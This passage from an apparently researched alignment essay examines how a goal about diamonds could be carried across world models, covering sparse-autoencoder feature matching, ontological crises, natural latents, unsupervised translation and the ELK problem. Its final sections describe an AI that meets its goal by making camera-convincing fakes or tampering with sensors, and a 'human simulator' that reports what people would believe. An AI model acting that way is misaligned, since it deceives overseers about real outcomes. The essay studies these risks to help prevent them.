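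Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder's unit for the more general feature stopped responding exactly when both were present. They also detected absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

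Absorption could make a goal incomplete. Suppose a feature responds to diamonds in general but not to industrial diamonds, because a more specific feature has absorbed those cases. A goal tied to the general feature then wouldn't cover industrial diamonds, and an engineer who checked the feature on a few passages about jewellery wouldn't notice the gap.

### One diamond, three features

One-to-one matching by relations can also fail when a feature is split. Suppose one system has a single feature for diamond, while another has separate features for diamond as a gem, as an abrasive and as a crystal in electronics, each responsible for a third of the activity. Both systems also have features for rings, grinding wheels, microchips and sapphire, which people use in all three ways. The table shows how similar the features' patterns of activity are within each system.

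| Feature | Ring | Grinding wheel | Microchip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond (first system) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gem (second system) | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| Abrasive (second system) | 0 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Crystal (second system) | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Sapphire (both systems) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The gem feature overlaps with rings as much as diamond did but has only a third of diamond's activity, so its similarity to rings is √3 times as high, or 0.52.

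None of the three features has diamond's pattern. If we match diamond with gem and sapphire with sapphire, the squared differences add up to 0.23. If we match diamond with sapphire, and the first system's sapphire with gem, the total is 0.21. (The similarity between diamond and sapphire contributes the same amount either way.) The wrong match fits better, so an AI with the resulting goal would make sapphires. This happens because the second system's sapphire is the only single feature that, like diamond, is linked to all three uses.

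Treating gem, abrasive and crystal as a group would restore the right pattern. But the search would have to work out which features belong together, and a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 700 billion groups of three.

### When two features count as the same

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, published in November, replace the yes-or-no question with fractions. Their method divides each feature among its counterparts in another dictionary:

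1. Run both autoencoders on the same documents and record h, the strength of each feature at each position.
2. Compute each feature's energy, the average of h². Rescale the energies so that they add up to 1 in each dictionary.
3. For feature j in one dictionary and k in the other, compute the similarity ρ(j, k) = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²]), where E means the average over the documents. It is 1 if the two always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they are never active together.
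4. Moving energy from j to k costs 2(1 − ρ) per unit. Find the plan that moves all the energy of the first dictionary onto the second at the lowest total cost. As in the colour experiments, an extra term favours plans that spread the energy out.
5. Divide the energy moved from j to k by the total energy of j. This gives the fraction of j that corresponds to k.

The method compares features by their activity on the same inputs, so every position in every document is an anchor. Gromov-Wasserstein matching also uses a transport plan, but it compares only the distances within each system.

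For an idealised split, the fractions can be worked out exactly. Suppose the gem feature accounts for 64% of diamond's energy, abrasive for 20% and crystal for 16%. Each part's similarity to diamond is the square root of its share, so the similarities are 0.80, 0.45 and 0.40. The plan correctly assigns those shares of diamond to the three parts. A one-to-one match that required a similarity of at least 0.7 would keep only gem. If the shares were equal, each similarity would be 0.58 and the match would find no counterpart for diamond. These results assume that the plan includes only these four features. In a full dictionary, thousands of others compete for the same energy.

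Absorption works similarly. Suppose the first dictionary has a gemstone feature and a diamond feature, and 36% of the gemstone feature's energy comes from passages about diamonds. In the second dictionary, the gemstone feature is inactive in those passages, and a combined feature represents both "gemstone" and "diamond". If the strengths of the two original features are proportional wherever both are active, and the spreading term is negligible, the best plan sends 64% of the original gemstone feature to its reduced version and 36% to the combined feature, which also receives all of the diamond feature.

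The diamond feature and the combined feature are active in exactly the same passages, so their similarity is 1, but their directions differ. If "gemstone" and "diamond" were equally strong in those passages, the cosine between the two directions would be only 0.71. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together. Features with nearly the same direction can also have opposite effects on the network's output, if later layers are unaffected by the part the directions share. As in Newman's argument, the question has no answer until someone chooses the relation.

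Real dictionaries showed partial correspondences too. The researchers trained several autoencoders, each with 64 features, on a tiny language model of children's stories. Two features from different runs both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan assigned 98.75% of the first feature to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second, so the second feature covered almost all of the first and other things as well.

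In three larger models, the mismatch was concentrated in features with little energy. The weakest features, with about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the mismatch, while the strongest, with about half the energy, accounted for only 16% to 29%. Most text doesn't mention diamonds, so a diamond feature could easily be among the weak ones. Suvorikova and colleagues also caution that a high fraction doesn't establish that two features have the same meaning or the same effect on the output.

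### What different models share

Comparing different language models is harder because their activations have no common coordinates. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) gave two models the same text and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or had no top words in common, and kept only one-to-one pairs. About 10% to 30% of the pairs usually remained.

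They compared relations only after this step. For the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, they computed the distances between the features' directions within each model and correlated the two sets of distances. The correlation was 0.195, compared with about 0.0004 for random pairs. A second measure, based on the linear combinations of each model's directions that agree most closely, gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs.

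The models clearly share some structure, but these results are weak evidence for structural matching. The features were paired using shared inputs, and the filtering removed most of the features that didn't correspond. The second measure allows more flexibility than a rotation. The correlation between distances is the measure closest to what a search by relations would use, and it is far below the 0.77 at which colours could be matched between people and GPT-4. Lan and colleagues also tried pairing features by meaning alone, which worked in some examples but not consistently.

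Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that each object has a small set of attributes, and that every model represents the object by adding up directions for those attributes. On this account, the attributes are the same for all models, but the directions, the strengths and the amount of noise differ. This would explain why models often agree on which items are similar but not on the exact distances between them.

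To test this, they trained autoencoders on 30 sets of embeddings of the same captioned photographs. An item's nearest neighbours usually matched better across two models when computed from sparse features instead of the original embeddings, especially if one model processed images and the other text. They also paired two models' features one-to-one so that paired features were active on the same items as often as possible. The pairing fit thousands of standard deviations better than it did with shuffled items. That rules out chance, but it doesn't show how many individual features had good matches. Both tests relied on knowing which items corresponded, since the models had processed the same photographs or their captions. In a separate test on single words, text models matched more closely on common words than on rare ones, which is another reason to expect trouble with rarely mentioned concepts.

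Researchers can avoid matching separate dictionaries by training a single one for several models. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three vision models. At each training step, the program encoded one model's activations for a set of images and used the result to reconstruct all three models' activations for the same images. By design, a given feature number refers to the same concept in every model. The method establishes this correspondence through the shared images and doesn't use relations between concepts.

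A single language model can also provide the common coordinates. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, matched entries between databases, biological vocabularies and formal languages for mathematics. A language model processed each entry in context, and an autoencoder converted its activations into features. The method gave more weight to features that were active for few entries and compared entries by cosine similarity. It matched "trainstation" in one database with "RailwayStation" in another, and two features related to railways and stations accounted for 93% of the similarity.

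With Gemma-2-9B, comparing rarity-weighted features worked better than comparing raw activations on all 12 tasks. For matching mouse anatomy to human anatomy, the mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.81 to 0.89. Without the rarity weighting, the features usually did worse than the raw activations.

The method needs no known pairs, but like word translation with large language models, it relies on one model that can already read both sides. An engineer could similarly check which features activate when an AI reads about diamonds, but would still have to find out whether the same features activate when it deals with actual diamonds.

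## Formal proposals for translating between two world models

The experiments so far show how well programs matched particular sets of data. Other researchers have asked, in general terms, when a translation between two world models exists and what makes one translation better than another. Their proposals come closer to guaranteeing a correct match, but each assumes something besides the two models' internal structure, such as a common set of sensors and controls, identical predictions, or knowledge of which translations are plausible.

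### Carrying a goal into a new model

When an agent replaces its model of the world, a goal about atoms, for example, may no longer refer to anything in the new model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis and suggests a way to resolve it.

The idea is to find a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. If U(s) is the value of an old state s, then U(φ(t)) is the value of a new state t. The map can be probabilistic, in which case t gets the average value of the old states it might correspond to. De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the models' structure and not on how their states are labelled. If the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, it should nearly be one.

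The models are simple machines with a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, the machine moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. A table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state under action x, and a table A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The search also looks for a second map, ψ, that carries old states to new ones. It tries to minimise

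Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where the subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D(P ‖ Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds up p log₂(p/q) over the matching entries of two tables of probabilities. It is 0 if the tables are identical and infinite if Q rules out something that P allows.

The first term compares two predictions of the effect of action x from a state in the new model. One is the new model's own prediction. The other is made by translating the state into the old model, predicting the effect of x there and translating the result back. The second term compares the predicted sensor readings, and the rest of the formula makes the same comparisons in the opposite direction.

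De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five squares.

The search started from random maps and made small changes for as long as they reduced the misfit. Different runs stopped at different maps. The best of ten runs matched each new end square with the old square at the same end, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square between the two old middle squares, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. Under this map, the right end has a value of 1 and every other square has a value of 0, so the agent keeps its goal.

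The nearly even split comes from the corridor's mirror symmetry. Reflecting both corridors and swapping "left" with "right" throughout turns every map into its mirror image without changing the misfit. If a single map fits best, it must be its own mirror image and so divide the middle square equally.

The same symmetry would make the two ends interchangeable if nothing distinguished left from right. De Blanc avoids this by assuming that both models use the same actions and sensor readings, since these belong to the agent's body. If a program also had to match unlabelled actions and readings, the mirror-image map would fit equally well, and an agent meant to stand at the right end would be just as likely to go to the left.

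Labelled sensors help only if their readings differ between the states being matched. Suppose a turntable holds a diamond and a cubic zirconia of the same size, and one stone at a time faces a camera. The stones look the same to the camera, and the only action is to turn the table. A map that keeps the two states as they are and a map that swaps them both have a misfit of 0. A half-and-half blend of the two has a misfit of 4 bits, so a search would end at one of the two perfect maps, and half the time it would be the wrong one. With the wrong map, an agent with the goal of keeping the diamond in view would keep the zirconia in view. If scales replaced the camera, the swapped map would predict "heavy" where the new model predicts "light", and its misfit would be infinite.

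De Blanc offers no proof that the best-fitting map is the right one, describes the method as ad hoc, and notes that it would take too much computation for large models. The method is also designed for a single agent that changes its own world model. Using it to translate between a person and an AI would first require someone to match what they sense and do, because they have different bodies.

A later theory of learning values from human feedback also uses observations to link the two world models. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, show when one set of features can represent everything that a person's own features can. This requires a linear map between the two sets that agrees with what the person would believe on seeing each observation.

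### Natural latents

If two agents make the same predictions, it is sometimes possible to prove that one agent's concept has a counterpart in the other's model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who both predict two observations, X₁ and X₂. These could be two batches of readings from the same stone. Each agent explains the observations by a latent variable, which is something the agent infers but doesn't observe, such as what the stone is made of. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

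- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows Λ, one observation gives no further information about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good approximate example. A thermometer gives the same reading anywhere in the container, and once we know the temperature, the motions of molecules in one region don't help us predict those in a distant region.

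Suppose that Alice's latent Λᴬ satisfies redundancy, Bob's latent Λᴮ satisfies mediation, and both agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Then Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ:

1. Alice can compute her latent from either observation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal according to her model.
2. Bob makes the same predictions, so they are always equal according to his model too.
3. Fix any value of Bob's latent. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂).
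4. Two independent quantities that could vary would sometimes differ. Since these never do, they must be constant.
5. Each value of Bob's latent therefore fixes a single value of Alice's.

If both latents are natural, the argument works in both directions, and each latent determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If Alice's latent satisfies mediation, she can be sure of a translation whatever latent Bob uses only if her latent is natural. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be computable from either one alone.

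The proof also suggests how to find the translation. A value of Bob's latent can be translated by applying f₁ to any X₁ that is possible under his model given that value. If engineers could make an AI generate the readings it predicts from a given internal state, they could translate the state by classifying those readings.

### Repeated measurements of one stone

Real measurements are noisy, so the conditions hold only approximately. Let ε₁ be the information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know Bob's latent. Let ε₂ be the uncertainty about Alice's latent that may remain after one observation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that

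H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

where H is the remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's.

Suppose a stone is equally likely to be diamond or cubic zirconia, and a tester identifies it correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Alice's latent is the kind of stone, which is one bit of information. X₁ and X₂ are two batches of readings, and Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly, so ε₁ is 0. The guarantee then depends on the size of the batches:

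| Readings in each batch | Uncertainty about the kind after one batch, in bits | Most uncertainty that Bob's latent can leave, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.086 |
| 7 | 0.014 | 0.028 |

The guarantee is almost useless with single readings, since someone who knew nothing about the stone would have 1 bit of uncertainty about its kind. With seven readings in each batch, Bob's latent must determine the kind almost completely, however his model represents it.

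Continuous quantities are harder to share between world models. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Knowing one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the other came up mostly heads, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. But the two batches give slightly different estimates of the bias itself.

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates how much this matters when the observations follow a bell curve. If a latent satisfies mediation exactly, at least one observation must provide at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits about it beyond what the other provides, where ρ is the correlation between the observations. This minimum approaches half a bit as the observations become more alike, but drops to zero if they are identical. The figure is nearly the same when the latent is the bias of a die and the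 observations are two long runs of rolls. The second run doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate and adds about half a bit, however long the first run was.

Exact natural latents are also fragile. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) gives the example of two people who each hold a random bit. If the bits are always the same, the people share one bit, and either can read it off. If a fresh coin flip replaces one of the bits 1% of the time, they still share 0.955 bits of information, but nothing informative remains that both can compute with certainty. This favours kinds over quantities, because a stone is either diamond or zirconia, and more readings can make the error as small as we like.

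### What both agents must already share

The proof's second step needs Alice and Bob to assign the same probability to every combination of observations. They must also mean the same thing by X₁ and X₂ and divide the data between those two variables in the same way. Under the strict reading of "relational structure alone", these shared observations count as outside help, and the proof depends almost entirely on them. The theorem connects each latent to the observations, and connects the two agents through those observations, without comparing the relations among Alice's latents with the relations among Bob's.

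This is reasonable in practice because people and AIs observe the same world. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes a case in which Alice thinks a list of numbers came from a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. If a researcher finds activations in the network that, once known, make the first hundred numbers independent of the next hundred, those activations must approximately encode the die's bias. The researcher needs the numbers to find these activations, but doesn't need to know how the rest of the network is organised.

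However, nearly identical predictions don't guarantee that two agents' latents can be translated into each other. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion. Their predictions therefore diverge by only about 50 bits, but Alice's natural latent contains a million bits and Bob's is empty.

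Some commenters replied that Alice and Bob believe in very different worlds, and that human experience and an AI's training data are unlikely to differ in this way. They are probably right about ordinary gems, but the example shows that a small divergence doesn't guarantee that a translation exists. In the forum discussion of *Natural Latents*, the theory's developers accept that their theorems don't always hold when two models agree only approximately. They say that another version does, based on Solomonoff induction, which weights every computable hypothesis by the length of its program.

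A very capable AI should predict many things better than people do, so the exact theorem would not apply to it. For a goal about diamonds, the disagreements would probably be largest in unusual cases, such as crystals that nobody has made yet. An AI trying to produce as much diamond as possible might well encounter such cases.

### Does a material kind meet the conditions?

*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a less technical essay, treats a kind, such as dogs, as a cluster of similar things. Whether a particular animal is a dog is a natural latent over that animal's features, because its fur, bark or genome alone is enough to tell. The general properties of dogs are also a natural latent, over large random groups of dogs, because any such group shows about the same properties.

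The concept of diamond satisfies redundancy fairly well, since density and heat conduction each distinguish diamond from cubic zirconia. It satisfies mediation less well. Nitrogen atoms can turn a diamond yellow and also reduce its heat conduction, so even among diamonds, colour gives some information about conduction. The proof can still apply, because it requires mediation only of Bob's latent. If Bob's model includes nitrogen as well as the kind of stone, people's simpler concept can still be a function of Bob's.

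But redundancy depends on how we divide up the observations. If X₁ is a photograph and X₂ is a laboratory test, the photograph leaves the kind uncertain, so the guarantee is weak. A commenter on the forum version of the paper argues more generally that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine. If a fake passed every test included in the observations, no latent computed from them could distinguish it from diamond.

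The essay argues that the choice of features hardly matters for dogs, because most sets of features pick out the same cluster. A reader objects that we know to look at fur and genomes only because we already know what dogs are like. The choice of features clearly matters for diamond, which looks like cubic zirconia but has the chemical composition of graphite. Another commenter nevertheless expects that separating a concept from things that only seem to fit it will be easy for "diamond" and much harder for "human values".

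Natural latents can also include more than the intended concept. Two cupfuls from the same tank of water share a chemical composition and a temperature. Knowing only that both are water doesn't make them independent, so "water" is not a natural latent over them, though "water at 20 degrees" may be. Freezing the water would add orientation to the latent, because the pieces of a solid share that too. To isolate "water", a researcher would have to compare samples that share only the substance, such as samples from different places at different temperatures.

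Even when the guarantee holds, it doesn't point to a single item in Bob's model. Bob's latent may consist of thousands of variables, or may just be a record of X₁, and "diamond" may be a complicated function of all of them. The concept could be present without being a unit, as with the feature that splits into gem, abrasive and crystal. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that everyday concepts will be more complicated structures built from several latents. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's annual research update, acknowledges that the theory explains what information a model has to pass around but offers much less on how to represent it.

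### Translating a language nobody can read

Natural latents require shared observations, but nobody can match what sperm whales perceive with English sentences about it. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* whether a program could still translate whale communication from recordings alone. They measure error as the share of texts that the program translates differently from a hypothetical ideal translator fluent in both languages.

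Their program has a fixed set of candidate translators and a prior, which gives the plausibility of any English text. It picks the candidate whose translations are most plausible overall. The prior could come from a language model given a description of the whales.

They illustrate this with Welsh. Suppose we know that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, herring eat small shrimp-like animals called mysids, and sharks eat sharks. Three Welsh sentences say that "siarc" eats "siarc", "siarc" eats "eog" and "eog" eats "bennog". Of the 24 ways to match the three Welsh animals to different English ones, only one makes every sentence true, with "siarc" as shark, "eog" as salmon and "bennog" as herring. Without the first sentence, a second match would also work, with "siarc" as salmon, "eog" as herring and "bennog" as mysid.

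For larger webs of facts like this one, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the error is at most proportional to

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

Here r is the number of concepts in the unknown language, n the number in English, d the average number of facts per concept, and m the number of sentences. The agreement α is 1 if the two languages contain the same facts about the concepts they share, and 0 if their facts are unrelated.

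Adding sentences reduces the second part but not the first. The first part halves when the number of facts per concept doubles, and quadruples when the agreement halves. A rich language therefore needs less in common with English than a simple one does. In simulations with random languages, accuracy also rose with the number of concepts in the unknown language.

This is the most encouraging theorem for structural matching, but it assumes that the facts are random. Large random webs with enough facts almost never have symmetries, and each concept's set of relations differs greatly from every other's. The theorem therefore doesn't cover near-duplicates such as diamond and cubic zirconia, the kind of rival that has caused the most trouble in real data.

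### How much data the number of candidates requires

A second theorem assumes that some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are nonsense in any language, and that neither whales nor English speakers produce them. It assumes nothing about how the unknown language is built. Here α is the share of these nonsense texts, whereas earlier it measured agreement.

A wrong translator will sooner or later turn a sensible text into nonsense. If it mistranslates a share e of texts, each text exposes it with a probability of about αe, so it survives m texts with a probability of about exp(−αem). To eliminate every bad candidate from a set of size |Θ|, αem has to exceed roughly ln |Θ|. The exact result is that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

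error ≤ (6/α) × max(1/m, 16/|T|) × ln(6|Θ|/δ)

where |T| is the number of different texts in the unknown language.

Suppose the language has 1,000 words and the candidates translate word for word. There are then 1,000! candidates, and ln(1,000!) is about 5,900. If α is 0.1, guaranteeing at most 1% error with 99% confidence takes about 36 million texts, and the language must contain at least 570 million texts. If the program had known translations to learn from, the error would be about ln |Θ|/m. Learning without known translations therefore requires roughly 1/α times as much data, as long as the language is large enough.

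If every one-to-one function from texts to texts were a candidate, ln |Θ| would be larger than the number of texts, and the guarantee would be empty however many recordings the program had. Goldwasser and colleagues note that someone who could choose a translator after seeing which texts are plausible could shuffle those texts among themselves without making any less plausible. Limiting the candidates in advance removes this freedom to build the correspondence afterwards, on which Newman's objection to Russell also depends.

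### What the prior adds

MUSE needs texts on similar subjects, but English texts cover subjects, such as smartphones, that whales don't communicate about. Goldwasser and colleagues instead require that the translations be plausible English, and that few other translators would also produce plausible English for every whale message. The translations may cover only a small part of what could plausibly be said in English.

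The prior also brings in knowledge about the world. In one example, a whale has returned from a reef where there were many sea turtles. A translator that turned "reef" into "ocean basin" in one paragraph but not in the next would produce an incoherent story. The language model GPT-3 gave that story about one ten-thousandth of the correct version's probability. Using "basin" throughout made the story coherent but still unlikely, presumably because GPT-3 had learned that turtles don't live deep in the ocean.

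Some of this knowledge is the relational structure of English, which an ordinary structural match could also use. But a description of the speakers adds information that neither set of relations contains. With only two Welsh sentences, two translations fitted the relations perfectly. If we told the language model that the sentences came from a leaflet about sharks, it would favour the right one.

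A prior can't remove every ambiguity. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a translator that swaps "left" and "right", an error that may make very few texts implausible. They say some such ambiguities can be resolved only with known translations, much as de Blanc's corridor needs labelled controls.

The guarantees cover only the average text, so a translator with an error of 1% could still mistranslate every text about diamonds if those made up one in a thousand. The theorems also don't cover how long it would take to find the best translator. With 1,000 factorial candidates, the search could be infeasible even with enough data.

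For an advanced AI, the most doubtful assumption may be that the correct translation never looks impossible. This is reasonable for whales, which probably don't know anything that would overturn human physics, but an AI might. If it had discovered something more fundamental than quarks, a prior built from human writing could assign almost no probability to a faithful translation of its model. The program would then reject the correct translator in favour of one that made the AI appear to believe what people already believe.

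## Diamond: locating one material kind and tying a goal to it

Neural networks that predict the behaviour of molecules and crystals offer some of the best evidence on how an AI might represent a material such as diamond. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Many read the three-dimensional positions of atoms. The set also includes models that read molecules written as strings of characters, models that process proteins, and versions of three general language models. Very different kinds of models arranged the same structures in similar ways in their internal representations, especially when the models were accurate and the structures resembled their training data.

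### How alike models of matter are

For most comparisons, the researchers gave the models the same 50,000 structures and recorded an embedding of each one from the last layer before the output. They then used four measures:

- **Centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA)** works like CKA but counts only pairs of structures that are close neighbours in both models.
- **Distance correlation** compares all the distances at once and allows for curved relationships between them.
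- **Intrinsic dimension** estimates how many numbers it takes to describe where an embedding lies.
- **Information imbalance** takes each structure's nearest neighbour in one model and finds its rank in the other. The score is twice the average rank divided by the number of structures, so an average rank of 500 out of 50,000 gives 0.02. Chance gives 1.

Models that read strings and models that read atomic positions were less similar to each other than to models of their own type. But the CKNNA scores between the two types were still higher than the highest known for image and language models. Protein models that read sequences and those that read structures were almost twice as similar as the most similar pairs of different types for small molecules. Intrinsic dimension was about 5 for a collection of small molecules and 8 to 10 for crystals and larger molecules, and it varied little between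 models.

The better a model predicted the energy of crystals, the more its embeddings resembled those of UMA Medium, the best predictor in the comparison. This fits the idea that better models converge on one way of representing matter, although UMA Medium, the standard for similarity, was itself one of the models compared.

On crystals like those in their training data, the weaker models disagreed with the accurate ones and with each other. Nearly all the models predicted energies badly on a collection of large molecules that most of them had not trained on, yet their overall arrangements of these molecules were more alike than their arrangements of crystals. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models were all missing the same information. However, the models agreed less about close neighbours than they did for crystals.

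Models can therefore be highly similar because they lack the same information. For crystals that nobody has made yet, agreement between models is weak evidence that they represent the right distinctions.

Training data also shaped the embeddings of familiar crystals more than model design did. Two models trained on the same dataset were more alike, even with different designs, than two models of the same design trained on different datasets.

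These comparisons don't test whether embeddings can be matched without anchors. Both models in each comparison received the same structure, or two descriptions of the same molecule, so all 50,000 structures served as known pairs. No one tested whether a program could recover the pairs from shuffled embeddings. Each embedding also represented a whole structure, often by averaging over its atoms, so the study doesn't show whether any model has a separate unit for diamond.

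### Four solids with the same bonding

Suppose an engineer searches an AI's model for a solid whose atoms each bond to four others of their own kind in a tetrahedral lattice. Diamond fits this description, but so do silicon, germanium and grey tin (the form tin takes in the cold). All four elements belong to group 14 of the periodic table and have four outer electrons to share.

Counting protons would separate carbon from silicon, germanium and tin, if the engineer could recognise protons in the model. Otherwise, the engineer needs to add more relations to the search. For example, carbon also forms graphite, in which each atom bonds to three others in flat sheets. Silicon and germanium form no such solid under ordinary conditions, and tin's other common form is a metal. Carbon atoms also link up in long chains and rings, which gives carbon far more known compounds than the other three elements.

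Differences this large survive a lot of noise. If a model linked carbon to 100 times as many compounds as silicon, deleting 90% of carbon's links at random would still leave it with ten times as many as silicon.

Measured quantities can help as well:

| Solid | Bond length, in ångströms | Density, in grams per cubic centimetre |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 1.54 | 3.5 |
| Silicon | 2.35 | 2.3 |
| Germanium | 2.45 | 5.3 |
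| Grey tin | 2.81 | 5.8 |

The engineer may not know what units the AI uses, but ratios between bond lengths are the same in any units. Silicon's bonds are about 1.5 times as long as diamond's, germanium's 1.6 times and tin's 1.8 times.

The engineer can identify diamond even from the differences in bond length alone, without knowing which end of the scale has the longer bonds. A match's score is the sum of its squared disagreements over the six pairs of solids. The right match scores 0, and the one that swaps silicon with germanium scores only 0.04. Every match that gives diamond the wrong partner scores at least 0.81.

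Suppose each bond length in the AI's model has an independent random error. The table shows how often these errors would put two solids in the wrong order.

| Standard deviation of the error | Diamond's bonds appear longer than silicon's | Silicon's bonds appear longer than germanium's |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost never | 0.2% |
| 5% | almost never | 28% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 38% |
| 20% | 7% | 44% |

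Bond length thus identifies diamond fairly reliably, but silicon and germanium soon become hard to tell apart as errors grow. Density separates those two much better. Even with errors of 20%, silicon would appear denser than germanium in only about one case in 200. Hardness, like bond length, mainly singles out diamond, because diamond is roughly seven times as hard as silicon, while silicon is only about one and a half times as hard as germanium.

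These figures depend on having the right list of candidates. If the engineer drops the words "of their own kind", cubic boron nitride fits the description too. Its boron and nitrogen atoms alternate in the same arrangement as diamond's carbon atoms, its bonds are 1% to 2% longer, and it is also extremely hard. With errors of 2%, its bonds would appear shorter than diamond's about a third of the time. Distinguishing the two would then depend mostly on one yes-or-no fact, that boron nitride contains two elements.

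Few people could estimate a bond length, so a chemistry textbook could supply the human side of this match. But someone would still have to know which numbers in the AI's model are bond lengths and which are densities, and that knowledge is outside help.

### Carbon bonded to four carbons

Yudkowsky's definition counts carbon atoms that bond to exactly four other carbon atoms. Naming carbon excludes silicon and germanium, but the definition fits diamond less exactly than it seems to.

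Lonsdaleite, a rare form of carbon found in some meteorites, also meets the definition. Each of its atoms bonds to four others, as in diamond, but the layers of atoms stack in a different order. In both lattices, any atom has 4 atoms one bond away and 12 two bonds away. The numbers first differ at three bonds, with 24 atoms in diamond and 25 in lonsdaleite. A description that only covers atoms up to two bonds away therefore fits both materials.

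The definition also counts the central atom of neopentane, a compound that boils at about 10 °C. That atom bonds to the molecule's four other carbons, so one in five carbons in neopentane counts as diamond. Adamantane has ten carbon atoms arranged as in a small piece of the diamond lattice, but none of them counts, because each bonds to only two or three other carbons. Most atoms in some hard, glassy carbon films do count, because they bond to four others, even though they don't form a crystal.

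An engineer could exclude these cases by requiring a large crystal with the right number of atoms three bonds away from each atom. But a human concept may not settle all of these cases in advance. Most people who want diamonds have never heard of lonsdaleite. If an AI filled a warehouse with it, the AI would have fully met the written goal, and someone would have to decide whether lonsdaleite was what those people had wanted.

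### Diamond, its image and its name

Some rivals for diamond are not materials. An AI that watches the world through cameras and reads what people write could have one item for diamond, another for things that look like diamond on camera and a third for things that people call diamond. In ordinary data, these nearly always occur together. One exception is the "Herkimer diamond", a quartz crystal from New York State.

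Suppose a model has seen 10,000 scenes, half of them with a diamond, and the camera was misleading in 10 of them: five showed a diamond that wasn't there, and five failed to show one that was. The items for "diamond" and "looks like diamond" then have a correlation of 0.998. Their correlations with any other yes-or-no item that is true in half the scenes can differ by at most 0.002. A search by correlations would be very unlikely to separate them.

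The difference becomes much larger once an AI pursues a goal. Suppose a real diamond costs 100 units to make and a convincing fake costs 1. With a budget of 1,000, an AI can make 10 real diamonds or 1,000 fakes that look like diamonds on camera. If its goal refers to looking like a diamond on camera, it will make the fakes. Only 10 of the 10,000 earlier scenes were misleading, too few to affect the match, but once the AI makes fakes, nearly every scene is misleading.

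Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this into a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a program that searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The model may contain the information that the cameras are wrong, and the problem is to extract it.

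The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the problem, describes the AI and the person as each having a Bayes net, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. *Prizes for ELK proposals* uses "direct translation" for the map people want between the two nets, which carries the AI's own variable for diamond to the person's. A search for any workable map may instead return a "human simulator", which passes only the camera readings to the person's net and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. Both maps give the same answers whenever people judge correctly.

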